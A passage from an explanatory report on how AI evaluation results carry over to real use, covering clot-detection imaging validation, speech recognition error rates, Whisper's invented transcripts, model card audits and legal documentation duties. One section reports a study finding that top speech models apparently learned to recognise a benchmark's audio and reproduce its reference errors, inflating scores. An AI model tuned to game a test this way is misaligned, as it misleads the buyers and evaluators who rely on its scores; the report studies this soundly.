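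Clot location alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the clearance result and Emory's. To reach 94.9 percent with these sensitivities, Aidoc's test set would have needed an implausible share of large clots, such as 46 percent saddle emboli and 54 percent in the main or lobar arteries. A different threshold or labelling errors are more plausible explanations, perhaps together with a milder difference in case mix. Nobody outside the company can check, because the clearance summary does not break down results by location. A breakdown would at least let each hospital estimate the product's sensitivity for its own patients.

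### Whether each hospital has to test

Researchers broadly agree that an imaging model needs external validation before doctors use it, and Suleman and colleagues want this validation to be mandatory. They disagree more about how much of its own testing each hospital should then do. Mansuri and colleagues call evaluation after deployment "a clinical and ethical obligation" and want continuous monitoring across diverse groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues consider success at one outside hospital only a snapshot, which also favours repeated tests.

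Relying on external validation makes sense when results vary little between hospitals. If a product's sensitivity was between 85 and 89 percent at each of 20 randomly chosen hospitals, the next hospital could reasonably expect a similar figure. Thousands of hospitals would be paying for local tests that add almost nothing, because the margin of error of a test with 100 clots would be wider than the differences between the hospitals.

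The published results for Aidoc's products vary much more than that. Mansuri and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which sensitivity ranged from 63.0 to 96.8 percent for the first product and from 50.0 to 96.4 percent for the second. Some of this spread must come from chance and from differences in versions, settings and study methods. Even so, a hospital that knew only the average would have little idea what to expect from its own installation. The need for local tests therefore depends on the product. A seller could reduce that need by publishing results from many hospitals, with the setting and version for each.

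The main objection to having hospitals check products themselves is cost. Soliman points out that community hospitals lack the money, physics staff and standardized protocols of academic centres. Yet they often have the most reason to check a product, because developers are least likely to have included them in their tests.

Small hospitals also have too few patients with the disease. To measure the first product's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 170 clots, or 1,600 scans at Emory's rate. A hospital with a tenth of Emory's volume would collect these in about a year. For the second product, it would need about 300 clots, which would take 24,000 routine scans and 13 years. By then, the company would have replaced the software several times, so the result would describe a version no longer in use.

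Soliman answers the cost objection by proposing a cheaper test. A hospital can alter a small set of public scans to imitate its own protocols, as in the nodule experiment, and run the model on them alongside its routine quality checks. This requires no proprietary scanner data or diagnoses of the hospital's own patients. It could show, for example, that a hospital shouldn't use a model on 5-millimetre slices. But the scans come from other hospitals' patients, so the test can't reveal a problem with the local case mix. Software like Aidoc's would also have to accept outside scans for testing.

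Emory's method reduces the cost of labels by using a language model, which can cheaply read tens of thousands of the reports that radiologists already write on every scan. A smaller hospital could do the same, as long as people check a good sample of the reports labelled as positive, because errors there distort the sensitivity estimate most. However, the reports don't record the clots that radiologists missed, which are the ones the second product would be most useful for finding.

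A local test needs far fewer scans if its purpose is to catch large failures. At Emory's rate, about 470 scans for suspected clots would include 50 clots, and a product with a sensitivity of 87 percent should find about 43 of them. If it finds only 30, something is clearly wrong, even though 50 clots are too few to tell a sensitivity of 87 percent from one of 80 percent. A hospital could reasonably run such a test before it starts using a product and again whenever the software, scanner or protocol changes. Between tests, it could track the share of scans that the software flags. A sudden fall from 10 to 5 percent would be a reason to investigate, though not proof that the software had become worse.

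More precise monitoring, especially for rare conditions, requires hospitals to pool their results. The seller is well placed to organize this because it sells to many hospitals and profits from the claim that its product works at all of them. Aidoc gave the Emory researchers its software's output for every scan in the study and could presumably do the same for other customers, who would then need to supply only the diagnoses.

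## Speech recognition across speakers, languages and recording conditions

Companies usually advertise speech recognition for a whole language, or for dozens of languages. Their customers have different accents and microphones, and they use it both for dictation in quiet rooms and for meetings where people talk over each other. Developers tend to summarise performance across all these conditions with one number, the word error rate, which depends heavily on how they calculate it and which recordings they test on.

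### Working out a word error rate

A program calculates the word error rate by counting the minimum number of word errors between the software's transcript and a reference transcript, usually made by a person, and dividing by the number of words in the reference. For example, a patient might say "I don't take, um, fifteen milligrams at night" and the software might write "I do not take 50 milligrams at night".

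| | Before clean-up | After clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | I don't take um fifteen milligrams at night | I do not take 15 milligrams at night |
| Transcript | I do not take 50 milligrams at night | I do not take 50 milligrams at night |
| Errors | "don't" became "do", "not" inserted, "um" deleted, "fifteen" became "50" | "15" became "50" |
| **Word error rate** | 4/8 = 50% | 1/8 = 12.5% |

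The second column follows the clean-up rules in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's Whisper. The rules ignore punctuation, drop fillers such as "um", expand contractions and write numbers as digits. On several test sets, they cut error rates by up to half. The rules seem fair for most customers, though a linguist who needs every "um" would want different ones. The remaining error could harm the patient, but it counts no more than writing "in" for "at".

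OpenAI wrote its rules for standardizing transcripts before scoring by looking for places where Whisper lost points unfairly, which could favour Whisper over its competitors. Radford and colleagues compared these rules with an independent set. The two sets gave similar results on most tests, but on three, OpenAI's rules lowered Whisper's error rates noticeably more.

A word error rate can exceed 100 percent because speech recognition software can insert any number of extra words. *FFASR* (2026), a test of speech far from the microphone in simulated rooms, reports such scores uncapped because they are a sign of invented text.

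Developers then average the error rates from several test sets, usually weighting each set equally. A product with an error rate of 3 percent on dictation and 35 percent on meetings has an average of 19 percent, but someone who uses it for dictation nine-tenths of the time and for meetings the rest would see about 6 percent.

### Equal on audiobooks and unequal elsewhere

For years, developers trained and tested English speech recognition on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. OpenAI instead trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a LibriSpeech-trained model that had the same error rate on clean audiobook recordings.

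| Test recordings | LibriSpeech-trained model | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean recordings | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Sentences read aloud by volunteers (Common Voice) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Interviews with African American speakers (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |
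| **Average of 13 tests, without the first row** | 29.3% | 12.8% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would have thought the models equally good. Whisper, like the image model CLIP, has high effective robustness, probably in both cases because the training data was varied. Even so, Whisper's error rate on meetings more than doubled when the microphone was distant.

Radford and colleagues call these results "zero-shot", meaning that OpenAI did not train Whisper on the training data belonging to each test set. Every test is therefore cross-domain in the sense that the dataset is new, but Whisper's training data may have included similar speech. The web is full of talks and interviews, and OpenAI removed overlapping transcripts only for the test sets it considered most at risk of overlap, naming the TED talks.

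A model can also get a good average without training on web audio. In the paper's detailed results, an NVIDIA model trained on a mixture of existing datasets has an average word error rate of 12.0 percent on the same 13 tests, slightly better than Whisper. Some of those tests probably share a source with its training data, so part of its success is in-domain. Whisper did better with the distant microphone and on recordings of dinner parties.

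The comparison also casts doubt on older claims of human-level accuracy. One study measured a human error rate of 5.8 percent on clean LibriSpeech audiobooks, and by 2021 the best model had reached 1.4 percent. But on other recordings, models trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as a person. Radford and colleagues explain that the person had not practised on audiobooks from the same collection, while the models had been trained almost entirely on them. Whisper roughly matched the person's accuracy across the tests. In a separate test on 25 recordings, its error rate was within a percentage point of the rate for professional transcribers working without software.

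### Accents and dialects

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five US cities, matched by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, and all five systems showed the gap. The gap was equally large on phrases that both groups had spoken word for word, so grammar and vocabulary can't explain it. The researchers attributed it to the part of each system that interprets sounds. However, the two groups' interviews came from separate research projects, so the recordings may also have differed.

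Those products are long out of date. Whisper's word error rate of 16.2 percent on CORAAL, the source of the Black speakers' interviews, suggests that accuracy has improved a great deal, although the excerpts and clean-up rules differ. It doesn't show whether the gap between Black and white speakers has narrowed, because CORAAL has no white speakers.

On speeches in the European Parliament, Whisper's error rate on the main English test fell from 11.6 percent with the smallest version to 7.0 percent with large-v2. On a separate set of speeches in accented English, it fell only from 18.8 to 18.6 percent. A seller who reported only the main test would have advertised an improvement that the accented speakers barely got. But such a small gain is odd for a model 40 times larger, so mistakes in the reference transcripts may account for some of the 18.6 percent.

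Later tests still find gaps. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) evaluated speech recognition on conversations between nurses and patients in home care. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, an article about software that writes nurses' notes, all four systems, including Whisper, did significantly worse for Black patients than for white patients. The differences were largest for emotional and social language, which nurses need to judge how a patient is coping.

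*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two commercial systems that answer spoken questions aloud, one of them OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2. They correctly answered 93.8 and 94.6 percent of questions asked in General American voices, but 88.1 and 89.8 percent of those asked in Mandarin-accented voices. The gap in percentage points is much smaller than the one in 2020, but the error rate still nearly doubled. The test measured comprehension rather than transcription, and the voices appear to be synthetic, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well systems transcribe real speakers.

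Usage data may understate such problems. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors made African American users feel othered. If some of those users give up on a product, its error rate among the remaining users will fall even though the software has not improved.

None of the 13 tests in the Whisper comparison is devoted to children or people with speech impairments, so Whisper's average across those tests doesn't justify advertising the model for a primary school or a stroke clinic.

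### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper writes a transcript one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the audio and the text so far, so it can produce a fluent sentence that the audio does not support. An early version often inserted a speaker's name, almost always the wrong one, because many web transcripts include names. OpenAI stopped this by briefly training the model on transcripts without speakers' names, but the model still produced other text that the audio did not support. When OpenAI released Whisper, it warned that the model might transcribe words nobody had spoken, The Decoder reported.

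In Whisper's model card, OpenAI recommends against using the model in high-risk settings such as decision-making. It also warns against transcribing people without their consent and against using the model to infer personal attributes. These uses are therefore outside the advertised domain, but anyone can download Whisper and build a product for them.

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured how often Whisper invents text. They used AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, and about 1 percent of the transcripts, or roughly 130, contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38 percent, or about 50, were harmful, for example because they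 described violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses, which are typical of aphasia, so the rate may be below 1 percent for fluent speakers and higher for some patients.

Invented text barely raises the word error rate. If 1,000 clips contain 25 words each and ten of the transcripts include an invented ten-word sentence, the inventions add 100 errors to 25,000 words, or 0.4 percentage points. Slightly better spelling of names could easily offset that increase.

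Invented text is easier to identify in recordings without speech, because the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues tested the same model in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), and it produced text for 86.9 percent. Neither figure predicts how often a customer will see invented text, because the rate depends so much on the sounds in the test.

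Researchers have found partial fixes. Aparin and colleagues cut the rate they measured from 86.9 percent to 27.3 percent by adjusting the model's internal activations, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80 percent without any such loss. Both results come from modified models, so a company that uses the standard version can't claim the improvement.

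Newer systems from other developers also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, comparison systems based on Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2 percent of noise recordings, against 4.5 percent for a model designed to avoid doing so. OpenAI's current model, GPT Transcribe, lets customers supply words they expect to hear, but OpenAI's guide advises them to check that this doesn't make unspoken terms appear. Developers can clearly reduce this fault, but a newer product's lower word error rate is not evidence that its developer has removed the fault.

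A seller can test for invented text without transcribing anything, by using recordings that contain no speech. Empty transcripts for 300 separate stretches of waiting-room noise would support a rate below about 1 percent in that waiting room, by the 3/*n* rule.

### What it means to support a language

OpenAI has changed how it defines a supported language for its Whisper model. An older version of its guide *Speech to text*, which survives in copies on other websites, lists 57 languages. It explains that OpenAI trained the model on 98 languages but listed only those with a word error rate below 50 percent, and it warns that quality would be low for the rest. The current version has no threshold and states that "Whisper supports 98 languages, but accuracy varies by language". The number of supported languages rose by 41 because the definition changed. OpenAI plans to shut down its hosted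 Whisper model in February 2027.

Whether a language met the 50 percent threshold depended on the choice of test. On Common Voice, Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 5.6 percent for Spanish, but 53.8 percent for Arabic and 70.5 percent for Serbian, both on the list of 57. Some of the Serbian errors may be correct words in the wrong alphabet, because people write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. The rates were 103 percent for Bengali and 128 percent for Mongolian, both of which the current definition includes.

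The amount of training data explains much of the difference in error rates between languages. Radford and colleagues found that the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in hours of a language. On that trend, cutting a rate from 40 to 10 percent takes 256 times as much data. But a developer may not know how much data it has in a language. OpenAI's data included 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh speech with English translations, and most of it was English speech that an automatic language detector had misidentified.

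Meta says its Omnilingual ASR models support more than 1,600 languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov et al., 2025) uses a stricter-looking threshold, a *character* error rate of at most 10 percent. The largest model met it for 1,237 of 1,570 languages, or 78 percent.

The same mistake can produce very different word and character error rates. In one of Meta's examples, a model transcribes the German sentence "was kommt als nächstes" (what comes next) with a single "m" in "kommt", which gives a word error rate of 25 percent but a character error rate of only about 5 percent. On audiobooks in eight European languages, Meta reports a word error rate of 8.0 percent and a character error rate of 2.4 percent for the same model. If that ratio held more widely, Meta's threshold would correspond to a word error rate of roughly 33 percent, which is stricter than OpenAI's old rule but not five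 times as strict.

The 78 percent also combines very different groups of languages.

| Labelled training data | Languages | Languages meeting Meta's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

The model misses the threshold for nearly two-thirds of the languages with the least data, where a buyer is also least likely to find an alternative. Meta deserves credit for publishing the breakdown, since "supports 1,600 languages" alone would suggest that the model works equally well in all of them.

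The style of speech matters too. One version of the model had a character error rate of 2.9 percent on a collection of mainly religious readings, and 20.3 percent on answers to everyday questions that Meta paid people to record. The two collections cover different languages, so style can't account for the whole difference. Still, the model could meet the threshold for a language when tested on religious readings but miss it when tested on conversation.

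Meta also uses "zero-shot" differently from OpenAI. For Meta, it means that the model had no training in the language but receives a few transcribed examples when someone uses it. On 32 languages left out of training, ten examples reduced the average character error rate from 31.0 to 14.4 percent. This large gain is evidence that the model generalizes to new languages, though the average error rate is still above Meta's own threshold.

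Omnilingual ASR performs more evenly across languages than Whisper. On the 81 languages that both cover, its average character error rate was 5.6 percent, compared with 22.6 percent for Whisper large-v3, and it did better on 65 of them. Whisper was slightly better on audiobook recordings in eight European languages.

### Leaderboards and new recordings

Buyers often compare products on a public ranking. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that covered 86 systems by March 2026. It applies nearly the same clean-up rules as Whisper and averages word error rates across eight English test sets, whose recordings it cuts into clips of up to about 30 seconds. Cohere's model had the lowest average, 5.42 percent, while Whisper large-v3 had 7.44 percent. On longer recordings, their averages rose to 9.73 and 11.2 percent. Some of the long recordings come from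 other sources, so length isn't the only difference, but a company that sells transcripts of hour-long interviews should quote the results for long recordings.

OpenAI's newer models have also improved on such averages. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports that GPT Transcribe has a word error rate of 3.31 percent on another benchmark, 0.7 points lower than its predecessor's and one point higher than that of the leader, ElevenLabs.

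Some of the progress on public tests may not carry over to other recordings. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, the European Parliament recordings that the leaderboard uses. About 3 percent of the reference words are wrong. For example, the references often leave out an opening "thank you" that is clearly audible, so a model that transcribes it correctly loses points.

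Lebryk and colleagues tested 11 open models. The six with the lowest error rates, between 5.4 and 5.8 percent, reproduced 18 to 30 percent of the mistakes in the reference transcripts. Models with error rates of 6.5 percent or more reproduced at most 10 percent. A model that reproduces 25 percent of the mistakes would have an error rate about 0.6 points lower than an equally accurate model that reproduces 5 percent, which is close to the whole gap between the two groups.

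The researchers then had synthetic voices read the same sentences. Copies of the voices in the test set triggered roughly the same mistakes as the real recordings. In many of the models, generic voices triggered far fewer mistakes, and copies of people who spoke in the Parliament in June 2026 often did too. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a real test clip also largely stopped five models from copying the mistakes. These models had apparently learned to recognise the benchmark by its sound. The effect was so narrow that they probably still transcribe other recordings faithfully, even though their benchmark scores are inflated. Hume AI, which ran the study, develops voice models itself, but it published its method for others to check.

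Private test recordings make it harder for developers to tune models to a benchmark. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes about 30 hours of scripted and conversational English from two data companies, in Australian, British, Canadian, Indian and American accents. The leaderboard's default average excludes these recordings, partly because the same companies sell training data to developers. To prevent developers from tuning a model to one accent, Hugging Face publishes only combined scores, such as an average for all non-American accents. A call centre in Mumbai therefore can't tell from these scores how well a product handles Indian English.

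### Errors concentrated in a few recordings

An average also doesn't show how errors are spread across recordings. Suppose one product has a word error rate of 10 percent in every recording, while another has a rate of 5 percent in 95 recordings out of 100 and 105 percent in the other five. If the recordings are equally long, both average 10 percent. A reader can usually follow the first product's transcripts, but the second occasionally produces nonsense. A seller could show the difference by reporting the share of recordings with an error rate above, say, 30 percent.

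Errors can also cluster at one point in a recording. *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* (2026) tested two small models that made three to five times as many errors on other public recordings as on LibriSpeech. In one test set, many clips were very quiet, and the models often missed the first words, which could turn a command like "don't call Anna" into "call Anna." Once the researchers had looked at where the errors fell, the fix was simple. Raising the volume cut these missing words from 1,042 to 51 for one model and from 725 to 17 for the other, and lowered the overall error rates by 3.7 to 6.3 points.

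*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for accents, emotional speech, background noise and conversation, and reveals failures that tests on clean speech miss. A seller could also report results separately for the words that matter most to its customers. For a medical product, these would include drug names, doses and the word "not".

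## Surveys of model cards: how the intended domain is documented

For models that anyone can download, the model card is the usual place to publish separate results for each accent, scanner or genre. Researchers have audited tens of thousands of these cards and found that developers write much more about how they trained a model than about where it works.

### What the original proposal asked for

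Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed documenting a model in one or two pages, divided into nine sections. The intended-use section lists the primary uses, expected users and out-of-scope uses. For example, a developer should state whether it built a plant recogniser for the whole world or for the Pacific Northwest. The out-of-scope entry is inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One example in the paper is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

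Another section covers *factors*, meaning the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may change a model's performance. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list both the factors that probably matter and those they tested, and to explain any difference, so that readers can see which factors they did not test. The card should give results, with confidence intervals, for each tested factor and for combinations of factors, such as age and gender. It should also describe the training data in as much detail as the test data or, if the training data are secret, at least state how they are distributed across groups.

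The sample card for a smile detector in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that may matter. It reports results only for age and gender, because the test photographs of celebrities had no labels for the rest. These results showed that the model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

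### From the proposal to a template

Hugging Face displays the README file of every model on its site under the label "Model Card". *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hugging Face did not check the content of these files when developers published a model.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* turns the proposal into fields, including direct use, downstream use (after someone adapts the model or builds it into a larger system), out-of-scope use, training data, testing data, factors and results. It has only one field for factors, so it doesn't prompt developers to list those they left untested. The out-of-scope field covers both uses for which the model will not work and uses that people ought to avoid. Only the first kind needs a test. For example, a warning that the model fails on short texts should be based on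 results on short texts, while a developer can forbid propaganda without measuring anything.

The template recommends reporting separate results for different tasks, domains and groups of people, but acknowledges that developers mostly report overall benchmark scores. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* gives more specific guidance on use, telling authors to name the languages, fields and domains where a model can be applied.

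### Trained on, tested on, meant for

If a model card describes "a model for legal text", the developer may have trained the model on legal text, tested it on legal text or only intended it for lawyers. The second sample card by Mitchell and colleagues, for a model that scores the toxicity of comments, describes the training data, test data and intended use separately.

| Statement | Toxicity model |
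|---|---|
| Trained on | Comments from online forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, labelled by crowd workers |
| Tested on | Artificial sentences, made by inserting words for groups of people into templates |
| Meant for | A wide range of uses, including helping human moderators, but not fully automated moderation |

The three domains differ a lot. The test's artificial sentences can show whether the model treats a sentence as toxic just because it contains the word "gay", as the first version did. A newspaper can't use them to estimate how many toxic comments the model will miss, and the card states that they cover only a small set of very specific comments.

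Model cards often describe training data incompletely. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that many models are trained partly on the outputs of other models, and that developers rarely disclose this in a standard way. The card for an adapted model may describe only the few thousand examples used to adapt it and omit the much larger body of data used to train the original model.

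Cards also state permitted uses through a licence or an acceptable use policy, but permission to use a model in a clinic is not evidence that it works there. Chae and colleagues found an acceptable use policy in 21.2 percent of the cards they examined.

### What the audits counted

In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found that only 39.62 percent of the 55,280 models on Hugging Face had a model card on July 4, 2022. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 378 cards, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and compared their contents with the sections that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

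About 52 percent of the sampled cards had a section on intended use, but that section was empty in 31 percent of all the cards, so roughly one card in five described a use under that heading. The section on training data was empty in a similar share, 30.2 percent, which suggests that software generated many of the headings and nobody filled them in.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that 32,111 of 74,970 models, or 42.8 percent, had cards, and that those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The study used a program to search every card for keywords that indicate each section.

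| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Only 32.7 percent of training sections discussed the training data, while 39.5 percent gave settings such as the number of passes through the data. Of the evaluation sections, 37.8 percent described the test data. Multiplying these shares by the figures in the table shows that about 24 percent of all cards described the training data in a training section and about 6 percent described the test data in an evaluation section. For most cards, readers therefore could not have worked out the tested domain from the card.

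More recently, Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 cards for different types of model. More than 90 percent covered evaluation metrics and roughly 60 percent covered out-of-scope use. Comparing that 90 percent with the 15 percent from 2022 does not measure progress, because Mamirov and colleagues counted even superficial mentions and did not describe their cards as a random sample.

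Documentation for less popular models seems to have improved little. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a documentation tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found named datasets for 39.35 percent of the models and technical limitations for 16.74 percent, the latter close to the 2022 figure. It found a stated domain for four models and an intended use for none. The count of zero intended uses can't be right, since people regularly find them when reading model cards. The tool also found no performance metrics in any card, so it probably can't extract some kinds of information.

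*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models in which training datasets were disclosed for only 14 percent.

Automated counts can be too low or too high. Mamirov and colleagues found information about use under 97 different headings, so a program that searches for only a few of them will miss the rest. A program may also count a heading with nothing useful below it. Nearly all the records that Erfan and colleagues generated had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text.

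Human readers avoid these mistakes but cover far fewer cards. Bhat and colleagues hand-graded 50 Hugging Face cards for models with over 5,000 monthly downloads, along with documentation from GitHub and companies. They concluded that most developers didn't provide meaningful and comprehensive documentation, particularly about how they had collected data and what their test statistics meant. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, read 18 cards of popular models and found intended uses, limits or risks in 12. With so few cards, the true share among popular models could be from about 41 to 87 percent.

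### How automated driving sets limits

Makers of automated vehicles have to be stricter about intended use. SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and geographical areas. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 originally limited systems that keep a car in its lane to 60 kilometres per hour, on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. Later amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres per hour.

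The system must also detect when it can no longer drive within its limits and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it has to reduce the risk itself, for example by slowing the car to a stop. A model card has no such mechanism. A model meant for English news will process a Welsh poem without warning the user, who may never have seen the card.

Developers could copy part of this practice. Just as a car can measure its speed, a program can easily measure a text's length, an image's resolution or the thickness of a CT slice, and refuse inputs outside the stated range. Enforcing Mitchell and colleagues' 100-token limit would take one line of code. Other limits are harder to enforce. No sensor can detect that a new hospital's patients differ from those in a pneumonia model's training data, so limits of this kind still require a written warning and a local test.

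### Rewriting a vague entry

Liang and colleagues quote a card with the warning that the model "may not generalize well for all use cases". This is true of every model, so no test could prove it wrong and no user can act on it. They also quote a better card, which describes the training data as mainly biomedical and notes that performance may be poorer in other fields. However, it doesn't include how much poorer, or which other fields the model has been tested in.

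Suppose the model finds the names of drugs in text. With invented figures, a bounded version of the entry could look like this.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training data | 40,000 English abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2010 to 2024 |
| Test on abstracts | In 500 abstracts from 2025, version 2 found 94% of drug names, and 5% of the names it marked were not drugs |
| Test on hospital letters | In 300 discharge letters from one hospital, it found 81% of drug names, and 12% of the names it marked were not drugs |
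| Intended use | English biomedical abstracts, where it should find at least 90% of drug names |
| Known weakness | Abbreviations that doctors use in discharge letters |
| Not tested | Patients' messages, social media and other languages |
| Enforced limit | The software rejects texts of fewer than 50 words |

A user can check the 90 percent claim with 300 drug names from separate new abstracts. If the claim is true, the model should miss about 30 at most, and the chance of it missing 40 or more would be under 5 percent. Missing that many would therefore be good evidence against the claim. The entry gives no accuracy figure for discharge letters, but a hospital that wants to try the model on them can use the 90 percent figure as a starting point.

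### Legal duties to document purpose and data

The European Union's AI Act will make parts of such a card compulsory for high-risk systems. Providers will have to prepare technical documentation covering the system's intended purpose and the origin, scope and main characteristics of its training data. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the provider intends the system to be used. This requirement ties the training distribution to the advertised domain more directly than any field in Hugging Face's template.

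The technical documentation is for authorities, while customers will receive the instructions for use. These instructions must state the intended purpose and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce the declared accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also include performance for specific groups and relevant information about the training and test data.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys, the new date is August 2, 2028.

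California's training-data law, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data and how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose. The law doesn't require test results, so a developer can comply without disclosing in which domains its model works.

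Many models fall outside both sets of rules. The leaf app isn't generative, and diagnosing plants isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Both jurisdictions also require some disclosure of safety risks, but Chae and colleagues note that these rules apply mainly to models above very high thresholds of training computation. A complete card is still voluntary for most models on Hugging Face.

### Disclaimers and readers

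A sceptic could argue that model cards mostly protect their authors. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production, in 89.2 percent of the limitations sections they examined among the 100 most downloaded models. Across all cards with a limitations section, 11.6 percent of those sections contained a disclaimer. Chae and colleagues criticise warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" with no explanation of how anyone tested it or when it failed.

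A Hugging Face tool may have added to the problem. It suggests text for the section on bias, risks and limitations, based on existing cards for the same type of model, or default text if the author doesn't specify a type. Hugging Face's *User Studies* reports that the tool increased the number of cards, but an author who accepts the suggestion publishes a limitation that nobody has measured on that model.

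Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they recommended outside audits too. A clear card also doesn't always stop a seller from advertising a model beyond its documented domain, as happened with the academic detector behind Workado's product. OpenAI's warnings on Whisper's card likewise work only if other companies choose to follow them.

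Hugging Face's survey is weak evidence that users in general want this information, because it asked only eight people, with different jobs, about their own habits. The section on bias, risks and limitations ranked second among the sections they would look at first. The respondents also found the sections on uses and limitations the hardest to write, which may help explain why so many are missing.

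Wu and colleagues found that among 66,909 models, the most downloaded tenth had a median card length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom four-fifths. This doesn't show that longer cards attract users, since developers may take more care over models that are already popular. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between downloads and the number of safety-related terms in the cards of the 500 top models they studied. The findings are compatible, because Chae and colleagues counted safety-related terms rather than measuring card length, and looked only at very popular models.

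Liang and colleagues tested whether adding detailed model cards increases downloads. One of them wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged. In the first batch, of 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2 percent, about the same as in the comparison group. In the second, of 16 models, they rose by 29.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 10.6 to 47.5 percent).

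The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because they uploaded the second batch only a week later, so its three weeks included the same holiday. The gap between the batches is larger than chance would easily explain, which suggests that something other than the cards affected at least one of them.

Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that cards prevent misuse. A good card should sometimes reduce downloads, for example when a hospital learns from it that a model has only been tested on abstracts. A more useful experiment would be to give software developers the same model with either a vague card or one that states the limits of its intended use, ask them to choose a tool for discharge letters, and count how many in each group test the model on such letters before using it.

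## Surveys of evaluation reports: whether the tested domain is disclosed

A hospital choosing an imaging product can rarely consult a model card, but in the United States it can read the summary that the FDA publishes for each medical device the agency authorises. Several research teams have read hundreds of these summaries and agree that most contain too little information to identify the patients, hospitals and machines the manufacturer used to test its product. The percentages they report differ widely, mainly because the teams counted different things.

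### What the FDA's summaries contain

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. It found clinical performance studies for 505 devices (55.9 percent). The summaries for another 24.1 percent stated that there had been no such study, and those for 19.9 percent didn't address the question.

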